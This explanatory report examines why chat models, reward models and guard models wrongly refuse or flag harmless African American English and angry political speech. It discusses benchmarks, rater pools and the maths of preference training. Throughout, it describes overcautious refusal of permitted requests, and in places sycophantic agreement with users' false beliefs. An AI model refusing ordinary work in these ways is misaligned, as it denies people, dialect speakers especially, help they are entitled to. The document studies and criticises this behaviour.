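# Over-refusal and misclassification of dialect and political speech by preference-trained safety models

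## What over-refusal and misclassification are, and which systems make these errors

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, and many also run a separate program that screens text for harm. Both safeguards sometimes make mistakes on harmless text. Over-refusal, also called false refusal or exaggerated safety, is when a model declines a harmless request. In content moderation, misclassification means labelling harmless text as toxic, hateful or unsafe. Since at least 2019, researchers have studied whether such errors affect people who write in a dialect more often, and a related worry concerns people who write angrily about politics. A newer question is how much preference training contributes to these errors. In preference training, people judge which of two responses is better, and the developer trains the model to favour the kind of response they chose.

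"She is at work and doesn't need anything" is a harmless sentence that many Black Americans might say as "She at work and don't need nothing." The first version is in Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in most American schools and media. The second is in African American English (AAE), which some studies call AAVE or African American Language. A filter misclassifies the AAE version if it marks it as toxic but passes the SAE version. A chat model over-refuses if a user asks it to translate the AAE version into Spanish and it responds with a paragraph about respectful language instead.

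A political post might read, "The council sold us out again. Damn cowards, all of them. Be at city hall on Saturday and make them hear us." The post is rude, but it is ordinary lawful protest. A classifier would wrongly flag it by labeling it harassment or incitement to violence, and a platform might then hide it. A chat model would wrongly refuse if the writer asked it to shorten the post and it declined or sent back a polite letter to the council instead.

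### A dialect has a grammar of its own

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group, with regular pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. The AAE sentence above follows a grammatical pattern that carelessly dropping words would not produce. AAE speakers can leave out "is" and "are" roughly where SAE allows a contraction, so "she's at work" corresponds to "she at work". They keep the verb where SAE forbids the contraction. SAE doesn't allow "I know where she's", for example, and AAE speakers also say "I know where she is". They generally keep "was" and the "am" in "I'm" too.

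"Don't need nothing" is a double negative of the kind linguists call negative concord, in which the speaker marks a single negation in more than one place. The two negatives don't cancel out, just as they don't in standard Spanish, where "no necesita nada" means "she doesn't need anything". SAE treats the construction as a mistake, but it doesn't show whether the writer is hostile. A filter that raises its toxicity score when these features appear is therefore responding to something other than harm.

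### Anger, profanity, hate and threats

"Toxicity" has no single definition, and the common definitions are broad. Perspective API, a free Google service that scores comments, has long been a standard tool for measuring it, although the service will close after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The forum software company Discourse, which offers a plugin for the service, describes the standard model as one for "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. Discourse also warns that friendly swearing can cross the threshold. The city hall post fits the standard model's description well, so a high score would be correct by that definition but would still be a poor reason to take the post down.

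The one label covers several different things. Anger is an emotion, profanity is a choice of words, and incivility is disrespect towards the person one is talking to or about. Hate is an attack on people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion, and a threat is a statement that one intends to cause harm. The city hall post is angry, profane and uncivil, but it is neither hateful nor threatening, because it attacks council members for what they did and calls people to a meeting.

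Some tools distinguish rude text from hateful text. The vendor profile *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)* lists separate Perspective scores for insult, threat, identity attack and profanity, so users lose the distinction only if they read the toxicity score alone. Some datasets, however, combine the two. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests its filter on a dataset that puts toxic language and hate speech into one category, so the filter's perfect score there does not show whether it can tell a rude text from a hateful one.

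Even careful definitions leave room for argument. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) instructs its automatic moderators to reserve "hate" for attacks on protected groups and to label hostility towards other groups, such as chess players, "harassment". Harassment also covers harassing language "towards any target", which could include a city council. The law varies too, and *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) notes that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States.

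### The chat model, the reward model and the guard model

The chat model answers the user, so it is the only one of the three systems that can refuse in the ordinary sense. It is first trained on a very large body of text and then aligned, a step Xie and colleagues describe as a combination of instruction tuning and preference optimization. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, some of which can be refusals. Preference optimization uses preference data, meaning records of which of two or more responses a rater (a person or another model) judged better or less harmful.

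Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which scores responses to requests. They train it to give a higher score to the response the rater preferred, then train the chat model to produce responses that score well. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the preference data itself.) A reward model errs when it scores harmless text too low. Users never interact with it, so its errors affect them only through what the chat model learned from those scores. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) says bias can enter at this stage because preference judgments are subjective and because the people who make them are not a representative sample.

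A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such model, an input guard helps decide whether to allow a request, block it or send it for further review before the chat model responds. When a guard blocks a harmless request, the user may see what looks like a refusal from the chat model, even though the chat model never received the request.

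Guard models mostly learn to reproduce the safe or unsafe labels that people or programs have given to texts. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used open models, learned from collected texts with annotations, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. HaloGuard uses about 1.26 million prompts that its developers generated from a written safety policy. The guard in *AfriGuard* (2026) learned from labeled prompts in ten African languages and English. Older toxicity filters typically learned in the same way, from ratings of single comments. None of this training depended on a choice between two responses.

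If a toxicity filter flags posts in African American English too often, it may have learned to treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity from the raters' labels or from the texts they labelled. Such a finding makes a similar problem in preference data more plausible, but it does not test for one. Preference raters usually compare two machine-written responses, and may never have to judge whether the user's own English is acceptable.

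Preference training does not cause every refusal by a chat product. Refusals can also come from instruction tuning, a guard model, or a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's request. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, ran their models on their own hardware partly because a hosted service might have added filters that distorted the results.

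### Counting the errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a system flags as harmful. In a made-up example, a filter screens 1,000 harmless posts, 950 in SAE and 50 in AAE, and flags 19 of the SAE posts and 10 of the AAE posts. The rate is 19/950, or 2%, for SAE and 10/50, or 20%, for AAE. The overall rate is 29/1,000, or 2.9%, which makes the filter look good even though its rate for AAE is ten times its rate for SAE.

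This calculation excludes harmful posts. If the stream also held 100 harmful posts and the filter caught 90 of them, 29 of its 119 flags would be wrong, about 24%. That figure instead measures how far to trust a flag, and it changes with the amount of harmful text in the stream.

For chat models, the corresponding measure is the refusal rate on safe prompts, which depends on what counts as a refusal. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A response that only offers an alternative, such as the courteous letter to the council, counts as a full refusal. A partial refusal both declines and helps, as when a model warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) makes a similar distinction between hard safety blocks and soft conversational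 evasions.

Counting refusals automatically takes less work than counting them by hand, but it is less accurate. When Röttger and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", they counted GPT-4 as refusing 13.2% of safe prompts, compared with 8.4% when they counted by hand. The search counted one helpful answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with condolences.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

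XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten types. Some use a violent figure of speech or a word with a harmless second meaning, such as "coke" for the drink. Others ask about crimes in video games, the definition of an alarming term, painful historical events or the private details of fictional characters. Two types concern discrimination, one against nonsense groups, such as white grapes, and the other against real groups but in nonsense forms. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

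| Model, 2023 | Full refusal, safe prompts | Partial refusal, safe prompts | Full refusal, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

These models are long out of date, but the two Llama 2 rows are still a useful comparison. They describe the same model with the same training, and a paragraph of instructions accounts for the difference of 24 percentage points in full refusals. Röttger and colleagues attribute most of the failures to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts to a word such as "kill" regardless of the sentence around it. They suspect that the word appeared mostly in unsafe examples during safety training, but could not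 check because the training data was not public.

OR-Bench automates the same idea on a much larger scale. Cui and colleagues had the open model Mixtral write about 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, including hate, harassment, violence and privacy. Mixtral then rewrote each one into five prompts that sound risky but are safe. Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The benchmark includes the prompts they judged safe, plus any they flagged that a model without safety training answered harmlessly, for a total of about 80,000. Across 32 chat models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

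Refusal rates on OR-Bench's hard subset of about 1,000 prompts need careful interpretation, because Cui and colleagues picked prompts that at least three leading models had already refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard set and 9% of the full one. More recent models can refuse far fewer of the ordinary OR-Bench prompts. Kucherenko and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, refused 21 out of 1,000.

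Guard models have improved as well. The October 2026 guard from Islam and colleagues wrongly flags 10 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a false positive rate of 4.0%, and misses 4.5% of the unsafe ones. On AEGIS2.0, another collection of safe and unsafe prompts, its false positive rate is 40.1%. At least part of that gap probably comes from labelling, since the guard learned one dataset's definition of "unsafe" and AEGIS2.0 uses a different one. Any false positive rate depends on which texts the labellers judged harmless.

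### What a low score leaves untested

None of XSTest's ten prompt types covers dialect or protest. Its prompts are short, simple English questions, and Röttger and colleagues caution that passing the test does not establish a general strength, although failing it reveals a weakness. OR-Bench has no dialect category either, though Cui and colleagues cite earlier work on hate speech classifiers that over-flag minority dialects. It does include some political prompts. One sample prompt requests a piece expressing "firm opposition to a particular group's actions", and another, which many models refused, asks about tactics for gaining an advantage in elections. Both are calm requests about political conflict and don't resemble the language of someone involved in one.

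The construction of OR-Bench may also exclude harmless prompts written in dialect. If the three voting models all tended to misclassify AAE as toxic, they would tend to discard the harmless AAE prompts that could reveal the same error in other systems. The second chance would restore some of these prompts, but the same models judge the answers.

The 4% measures how often one guard model misclassifies harmless questions because they contain alarming words. It doesn't measure errors on text like "She at work and don't need nothing" or the city hall post.

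Other benchmarks do little to fill this gap. SORRY-Bench rewrites its prompts in slang, with misspellings and in several languages, but all 440 of the original prompts are unsafe, so refusing them is correct. *TukaBench* (2026) does include safe prompts, in English and six African languages. Refusal rates were often near 50%, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. Off-target or incoherent answers were more common in the African languages, but a count of refusals would miss them. Tests on English dialects exist outside the standard benchmarks. In one, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of AAE prompts and 39% of SAE prompts.

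Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench varies what a prompt reveals about its writer, which can affect whether a model refuses even when the request stays the same. Kucherenko and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm a defense lawyer" before harmless OR-Bench prompts, and refusals rose significantly in three of the four models they tested. Dialect also reveals something about the writer, even when the writer doesn't state it.

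## How raters' judgments can turn into refusals

When a user asks a model to translate "She at work and don't need nothing" into Spanish, a rater may have to choose between the translation and a refusal with advice about respectful language. If enough raters pick the refusal, the trained model will refuse such requests more often, even though nobody wrote a rule about African American English. The standard mathematics of preference training gives a rough estimate of the increase.

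### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It gives every response a score, called its reward, and assumes that a rater's choice between responses A and B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, raters choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

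In training, the developer uses the formula to infer rewards from raters' choices, adjusting the reward model until it makes those choices as probable as possible. If many raters compare the same two responses, A and B, and a share p of them choose A, the best-fitting value for A's reward minus B's is ln(p/(1 − p)).

The share p always comes from a particular group of people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, treats the labels as samples from a population's preferences. Pooling many people's comparisons produces a single score that depends partly on whom the developer sampled. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference".

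### From rewards to behaviour

When the developer trains the chat model on these rewards, a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, training maximises

expected reward − β × drift

Drift here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's response probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

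new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must add up to 1. A small β penalizes drift only weakly, so even slight differences in reward change the model's behaviour a lot. Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity. DPO has the same solution, so it does not avoid the effect.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A model receives harmless messages in a dialect, and raters compare a refusal with a helpful answer. Raters from outside the dialect's community prefer the refusal 60% of the time, perhaps because they misread the messages as rude. Community members prefer it 10% of the time. If outsiders make up 90% of the rater pool, raters prefer the refusal in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% of comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 in favour of refusing.

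Before preference training, the model refused 5% of these messages. Training on judgments that favor refusal by a narrow majority, with β at 0.1, multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(0.20/0.1), about 7.4. This raises the refusal rate to about 28%, more than five times the original rate.

With equal numbers of outsiders and community members, the refusal wins only 35% of comparisons. The gap becomes negative, at about −0.62, and refusals almost disappear, even though no rater in the example has changed their mind. The two responses tie when outsiders make up 80% of the pool, and above that share the refusal wins most comparisons.

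Developers often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote before training. If five raters drawn at random from the pool vote on each comparison, a refusal preferred by 55% of the pool wins a majority about 59% of the time, and one preferred by 35% wins about 24% of the time. Voting increases the leading side's advantage, and training then magnifies it.

| Outsiders in the pool | Choices favouring refusal | Reward gap | Refusal rate after training | Refusal rate after training on five-rater votes |
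|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | +0.41 | 75% | 99% |
| 90% | 55% | +0.20 | 28% | 70% |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 | about 0.01% | under 0.001% |

These figures depend heavily on β. At 0.5, the 55% pool would raise refusals only from 5% to about 7%. But 0.1 is a realistic value. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) used it to train three small models with DPO in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. The figures also depend on the starting rate. With the same pool and a β of 0.1, a model that refused one message in a thousand before training would refuse about seven in a thousand afterwards.

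*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the same mechanism for a different fault, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. One of its results also applies to refusals: only comparisons between a refusal and a helpful answer can change the reward gap between the two kinds of response, while comparing two refusals teaches the model which refusal raters prefer.

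A refusal can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than helping. Suppose it beats each of nine mediocre answers 60% of the time but loses to one excellent answer 99% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons on average, yet the average reward gap slightly favours helping, because the one lopsided loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. The result therefore depends on the quality of the helpful answers raters see, as well as on what they think of the dialect.

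Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the sign of the reward gap between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it predicts a model's behaviour. For each question, they generated 64 responses of each kind and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a model draft several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of drafts grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had earned the higher average reward and less common on the others. This supports the claim that reward differences affect behaviour, although the researchers selected among drafts instead of retraining the model and did not study refusals.

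### Five routes to the same refusal

The 60% and 90% in the worked example are assumptions. Real preference data could end up favouring refusals of dialect or angry political speech in at least five ways.

**The rater pool can be unrepresentative**, as in the example. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even to students who need it.

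Even a very large dataset may not dilute such a bias. In the example above, a thousand times as many ratings from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of the 55%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to argue that a systematic bias can remain after ratings are pooled, though it considers a different group, raters in distress. Its parameter values are illustrative, so it shows that this could happen but not how large the effect is.

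**Averaging or voting can erase disagreement.** Even a pool of raters that matches the population can leave a minority with little influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training one reward model on everybody's choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Borda count doesn't measure how much each person cares, so an outsider who finds a refusal slightly more comfortable has the same weight as a dialect speaker who needed a translation for work. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls one likely result "minority erasure", in which averaging removes rare but important preferences.

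The way developers handle disagreement among raters can noticeably change a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained seven models with DPO on toxicity ratings from people in the United States and Germany. Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.16 for a majority vote and 0.04 for using only unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating also gives a model more training data, but averaging the ratings did nearly as well (0.23), so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The researchers measured toxicity, not refusals, so a majority vote might raise or lower refusals. In the worked example, the direction depends on which side has the majority.

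**Too few dialect examples** can lead a reward model to favour refusal even when the raters are fair. If the dataset contains only five comparisons of this kind, and they come from the balanced pool, which favours refusal 35% of the time, the chance that at least three favour refusal is again about 24%. Small samples can also produce the opposite error. With the 55% pool, there is a 41% chance that at least three of the five favour helping. A reward model trained on little of a dialect may also misapply what it learned from SAE.

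Mire and colleagues found examples of both errors when they converted prompts and responses from Standard American English (SAE) into African American English (AAE). For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher in SAE but a response giving out a PIN higher in AAE. For a question about where to euthanise a sick dog, another scored a sympathetic answer higher in SAE but a flat refusal higher in AAE. They suggest a shortage of AAE in preference data as a plausible, partial explanation. These are selected examples, and because a rule-based program did the conversion, unnatural phrasing could account for some of the difference.

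A model can learn to refuse prompts because they contain words that occur mostly in the "harmful" training data. XSTest exposed this lexical overfitting with words such as "kill", and it can also happen with slurs. If 90 of every 100 training prompts that contain a slur call for a refusal, a model that refuses all of them is right 90 times, but it will also refuse people who reclaim the slur by using it with pride about their own group. Ordinary identity terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" carry the same risk. Chehbouni and colleagues found both words more often in the harmlessness part of a popular preference dataset than in the helpfulness part.

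Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the general mechanism in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training prompts while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned prompts before safety training and 71% afterwards. When GPT-4o reworded them to drop most of the original details, the trained model refused 45%. The model refused harmless requests more often when their wording was closer to that of the harmful data.

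The remedy in that study points to the same cause. In one comparison, Xue and colleagues balanced the harmful prompts with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, and the model still refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With only 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned prompts, it refused 1%. However, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that got past the model rose from 1% to 8%. The models in these tests learned to refuse by imitating refusals, not from preference data, and the prompts were not about dialect or identity.

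A rater told to choose the less harmful response, with no definition of harm, may reason that a refusal can't hurt anyone. The rater may also take "harmless" to mean inoffensive, and mark down an answer that keeps the swearing in a protest post. Chehbouni and colleagues note that raters for the dataset they audited had no explicit definition of harm. Raters' priorities can also change. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early OpenAI paper on preference training, labellers put helpfulness first when they rated the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The paper already warned that models taught to refuse might come to refuse innocuous instructions.

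*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), another OpenAI paper, says that raters without precise instructions may fall back on personal biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. In one of the paper's experiments, some raters favoured responses to messages about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

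But their main experiment suggests that clear instructions aren't enough. The raters had detailed scoring guidelines and months of experience with similar safety prompts, yet the first model trained on their data refused every safe prompt in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which too few of the comparisons for safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating. Under Shapira and colleagues' analysis, this shortage of mixed comparisons would be a problem. In human evaluations of the main models, the one trained on human safety data still refused 15% of safe prompts, compared with 2% for a model trained without safety data.

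### The rival explanation: pretraining

In all five routes, the bias comes from the preference data or the way developers combine it. It could instead come from pretraining, the model's first training on a very large body of text. If AAE often appears alongside insults or crime in that text, the model may associate the dialect with them before any rater sees its responses.

Suppose the reward gap in the penalised solution is again 0.20, but raters treat SAE and AAE messages exactly alike. A model that refuses 5% of SAE messages and 10% of AAE messages before preference training will refuse 28% and 45% afterwards. The difference grows from 5 percentage points to 17, which could look like rater bias even though the preference data contains no dialect bias.

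Pretraining can also influence the reward, since developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on different base models rewarded different values even after identical preference training, though large amounts of preference data could narrow the gap. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model.

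### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors, and a different remedy.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative pool | Refusals where outsiders and community members disagree, however large the dataset | More raters from the community |
| Averaging or voting | The same ratings produce different models under different ways of combining them | Keeping individual or group ratings |
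| Too few dialect examples | Missed harm as well as false alarms | More dialect comparisons, from any competent raters |
| Terms mostly in harmful data | Refusals that follow the word, whatever the dialect | Harmless examples containing the same terms |
| Vague instructions | More refusals of blunt or angry text in every dialect | A clear definition of harm, with the same raters |
| Pretraining | A dialect gap before preference training begins | A different base model or pretraining text |

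Missed harm is useful evidence that the training data has too few dialect comparisons, but an unrepresentative rater pool could also cause it. Raters who don't know a dialect may overlook real threats in it as well as mistake jokes for insults. Adding many more dialect comparisons from the same raters would better separate the two explanations. Both kinds of error should shrink if scarcity is the cause, but persist or become more consistent if the raters' judgment is.

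The effects of the rater pool and the instructions are also hard to separate, because vague instructions leave more room for outsiders' assumptions. An experiment could give outsiders and community members both a vague definition of harm and a precise one. If the precise definition made the two groups' choices similar, changing the instructions would be the better intervention. If the groups still disagreed, the developer would have to decide whose judgment should count.

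To test the pretraining explanation, researchers can compare the same model before and after preference training, but they should compare odds as well as percentages. In the pretraining example, the odds of refusal are about 2.1 times as high in AAE as in SAE, both before and after training. The gap in percentage points widens only because training multiplies both odds by the same factor. A higher ratio after training would suggest that preference training had added a bias of its own.

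Several causes can operate at once. A developer might start from a base model that already associates a dialect with danger, collect few messages in that dialect, recruit raters from outside the community that speaks it, and give them vague instructions. Fixing one of these problems would then reduce refusals without eliminating them, and the reduction would not rule out the other causes.

### What the model leaves out

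Raters compare responses, not dialects, so a rater's dislike of a dialect affects the data only if it changes which response the rater picks. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that preference labels show which response a rater preferred but not why. In the worked example, the label would be the same whether the outsiders chose the refusal because the message offended them or because the helpful answer imitated the dialect badly.

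The worked example also assumes a single type of message and enough data to fit its reward gap exactly. A real reward model learns from many kinds of comparison together and carries patterns from one to another, so it can penalise a dialect that its raters never judged. It can also depart from the judgments it was trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. A balanced rater pool makes a fair model more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

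Real training may stop well short of the exact solution, and developers combine preferences with other signals. Mu and colleagues supplemented the reward learned from human preferences with one based on written rules about when and how to refuse. Adding these rules to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusals by 16%. In such a system, a dialect gap in the preference data might shrink or disappear before it reached users, but a badly written rule could create a gap that no rater intended.

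Some rater preferences discourage refusals. Shapira and colleagues' raters may reward agreement with the user, which would favour going along with an angry political post. The same raters might reward caution when the post contains profanity. The Bradley-Terry model can represent both tendencies, but predicting which is stronger requires data on who the raters were and what they chose.

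## Who supplies preference data and whose language it contains

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published surveys of the people who rated responses for their language models. The groups were small and, where data on education are available, unusually well educated. Researchers have since recruited larger and more varied groups, but found that the responses they could offer those raters were too similar. African American English is also very rare in the text that models learn from. These facts help show whether the conditions for a biased reward exist, but only testing a model can establish whether it refuses more often as a result.

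### The raters behind early models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose values such training reflects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the results of an anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. Ten identified as Southeast Asian, six as White and two as Black, and respondents could choose more than one answer. Only 17% were American, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. At most two respondents could have been Black Americans, and the survey did not ask about dialect.

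OpenAI's screening of candidates may have mattered as much as their backgrounds. The researchers marked a set of texts as sensitive or not, then favoured candidates who agreed with them, using a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, violent, judgmental and political text. If the researchers had flagged the city hall post, a candidate who found it unremarkable would have scored lower. OpenAI said it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. This may have widened the team's knowledge, but candidates still scored higher on the agreement test if they shared the researchers' sense of what was sensitive.

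Anthropic's early Helpful and Harmless dataset, which many researchers still use, drew on 115 raters, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when Anthropic looked for its most prolific contributors. If that share held across all 169,352 comparisons, those 20 workers averaged about 6,800 choices each.

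A pool that small can miss a community by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that one American adult in ten speaks AAE. A random draw of 20 people would include no AAE speakers 12% of the time, and at most one 39% of the time.

Anthropic's workers lived in the United States and came mainly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Bai and colleagues selected them by spot-checking their writing rather than the quality of their choices. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges. A worker who chatted in African American English (AAE) could fail such a check if the reviewer mistook the dialect for careless English. Bai and colleagues don't report such a case or describe how reviewers handled dialect.

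The workers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Longer instructions for the helpfulness conversations added that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, which might lead a rater to prefer a courteous letter to the council over a shortened angry post. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so much of the data reflects individual taste or noise. Anthropic surveyed the workers' demographics anonymously, so outsiders can't match any group to its choices.

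*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from a related Anthropic project, gives clearer figures for its 324 American crowdworkers, who tried to provoke harmful responses. White people made up 79% of them, close to the census figure of 75.8%. The workers differed more from the population in education, with 66% holding a college degree, twice the national share of 32.9%. Because American schools teach SAE, highly educated workers may be quicker to hear other varieties as wrong, although nobody tested these workers for that.

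OpenAI surveyed 21 labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and found a range of backgrounds, but with more White and American people than others. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reports 116 participants in its safety annotation task and acknowledges that its crowdworkers may not reflect the model's users, with people aged 25 to 34 overrepresented. LaMDA's raters scored responses individually, so their ratings were not strictly preference data.

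All these surveys are too old to describe the raters behind current models, and outsiders have struggled to learn more. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* noted that OpenAI had disclosed few details of how it collected feedback for ChatGPT, and relied on the InstructGPT records instead. In 2025, Mire and colleagues reported that limited information was available about who had annotated most reward-model datasets. They could not identify any public training data for four of the 17 reward models they tested, including two from the InternLM family. In 2026, Meta gave a much fuller account of its raters, including their countries, pay and training, but the account covered a research dataset rather than Meta's own chat products.

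### What a wider pool preferred

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to record disagreement that a small pool of raters would hide. The participants included samples meant to match the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations with chat models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, and they linked each rating to an anonymised profile of the person who gave it.

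The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Chance may explain some of these shifts, because rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a good deal.

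PRISM participants gave refusals lower scores, and the penalty was larger than for disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." This is evidence against simply assuming that raters reward refusal, as the worked example does with its figure of 60% for raters from outside the dialect's community. However, PRISM participants were rating answers to their own messages, and few people like having their own request declined, so the result may not apply to raters who read a stranger's message in an unfamiliar dialect. Together, refusals and the other features in the analysis, such as length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

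Kirk and colleagues then simulated a group of 100 people choosing one model for everybody. When the group included only White Americans, average satisfaction across the whole US sample tended to be higher than with a representative group, but non-White participants were worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-White group. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the top choice in only 45% of the conversations where it was an option. The simulation measured general satisfaction, not refusals, but it is an empirical example of a minority losing out when one group's preferences, or an average, determine which model everybody gets.

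PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English and work through an online platform. The survey recorded ethnicity and English proficiency but not dialect. Because not every Black American speaks African American English (AAE), researchers can't use the ethnicity data to determine what AAE speakers in particular prefer.

### Why more varied raters are not enough

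Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One rater would prefer an answer that draws on the user's faith, and another a secular one. If the chat model offers only secular answers, both raters will pick one of those, and the data won't record the first rater's preference.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for them, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, each with four responses. One response was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced between them.

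The analysis used two dimensions from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Secular or self-expression answers scored 1, balanced answers 0.5, and traditional or survival answers 0. Each person's average scores gave their position on the two dimensions. In all five countries, most people clustered near the middle, but substantial numbers fell in each of the four corners.

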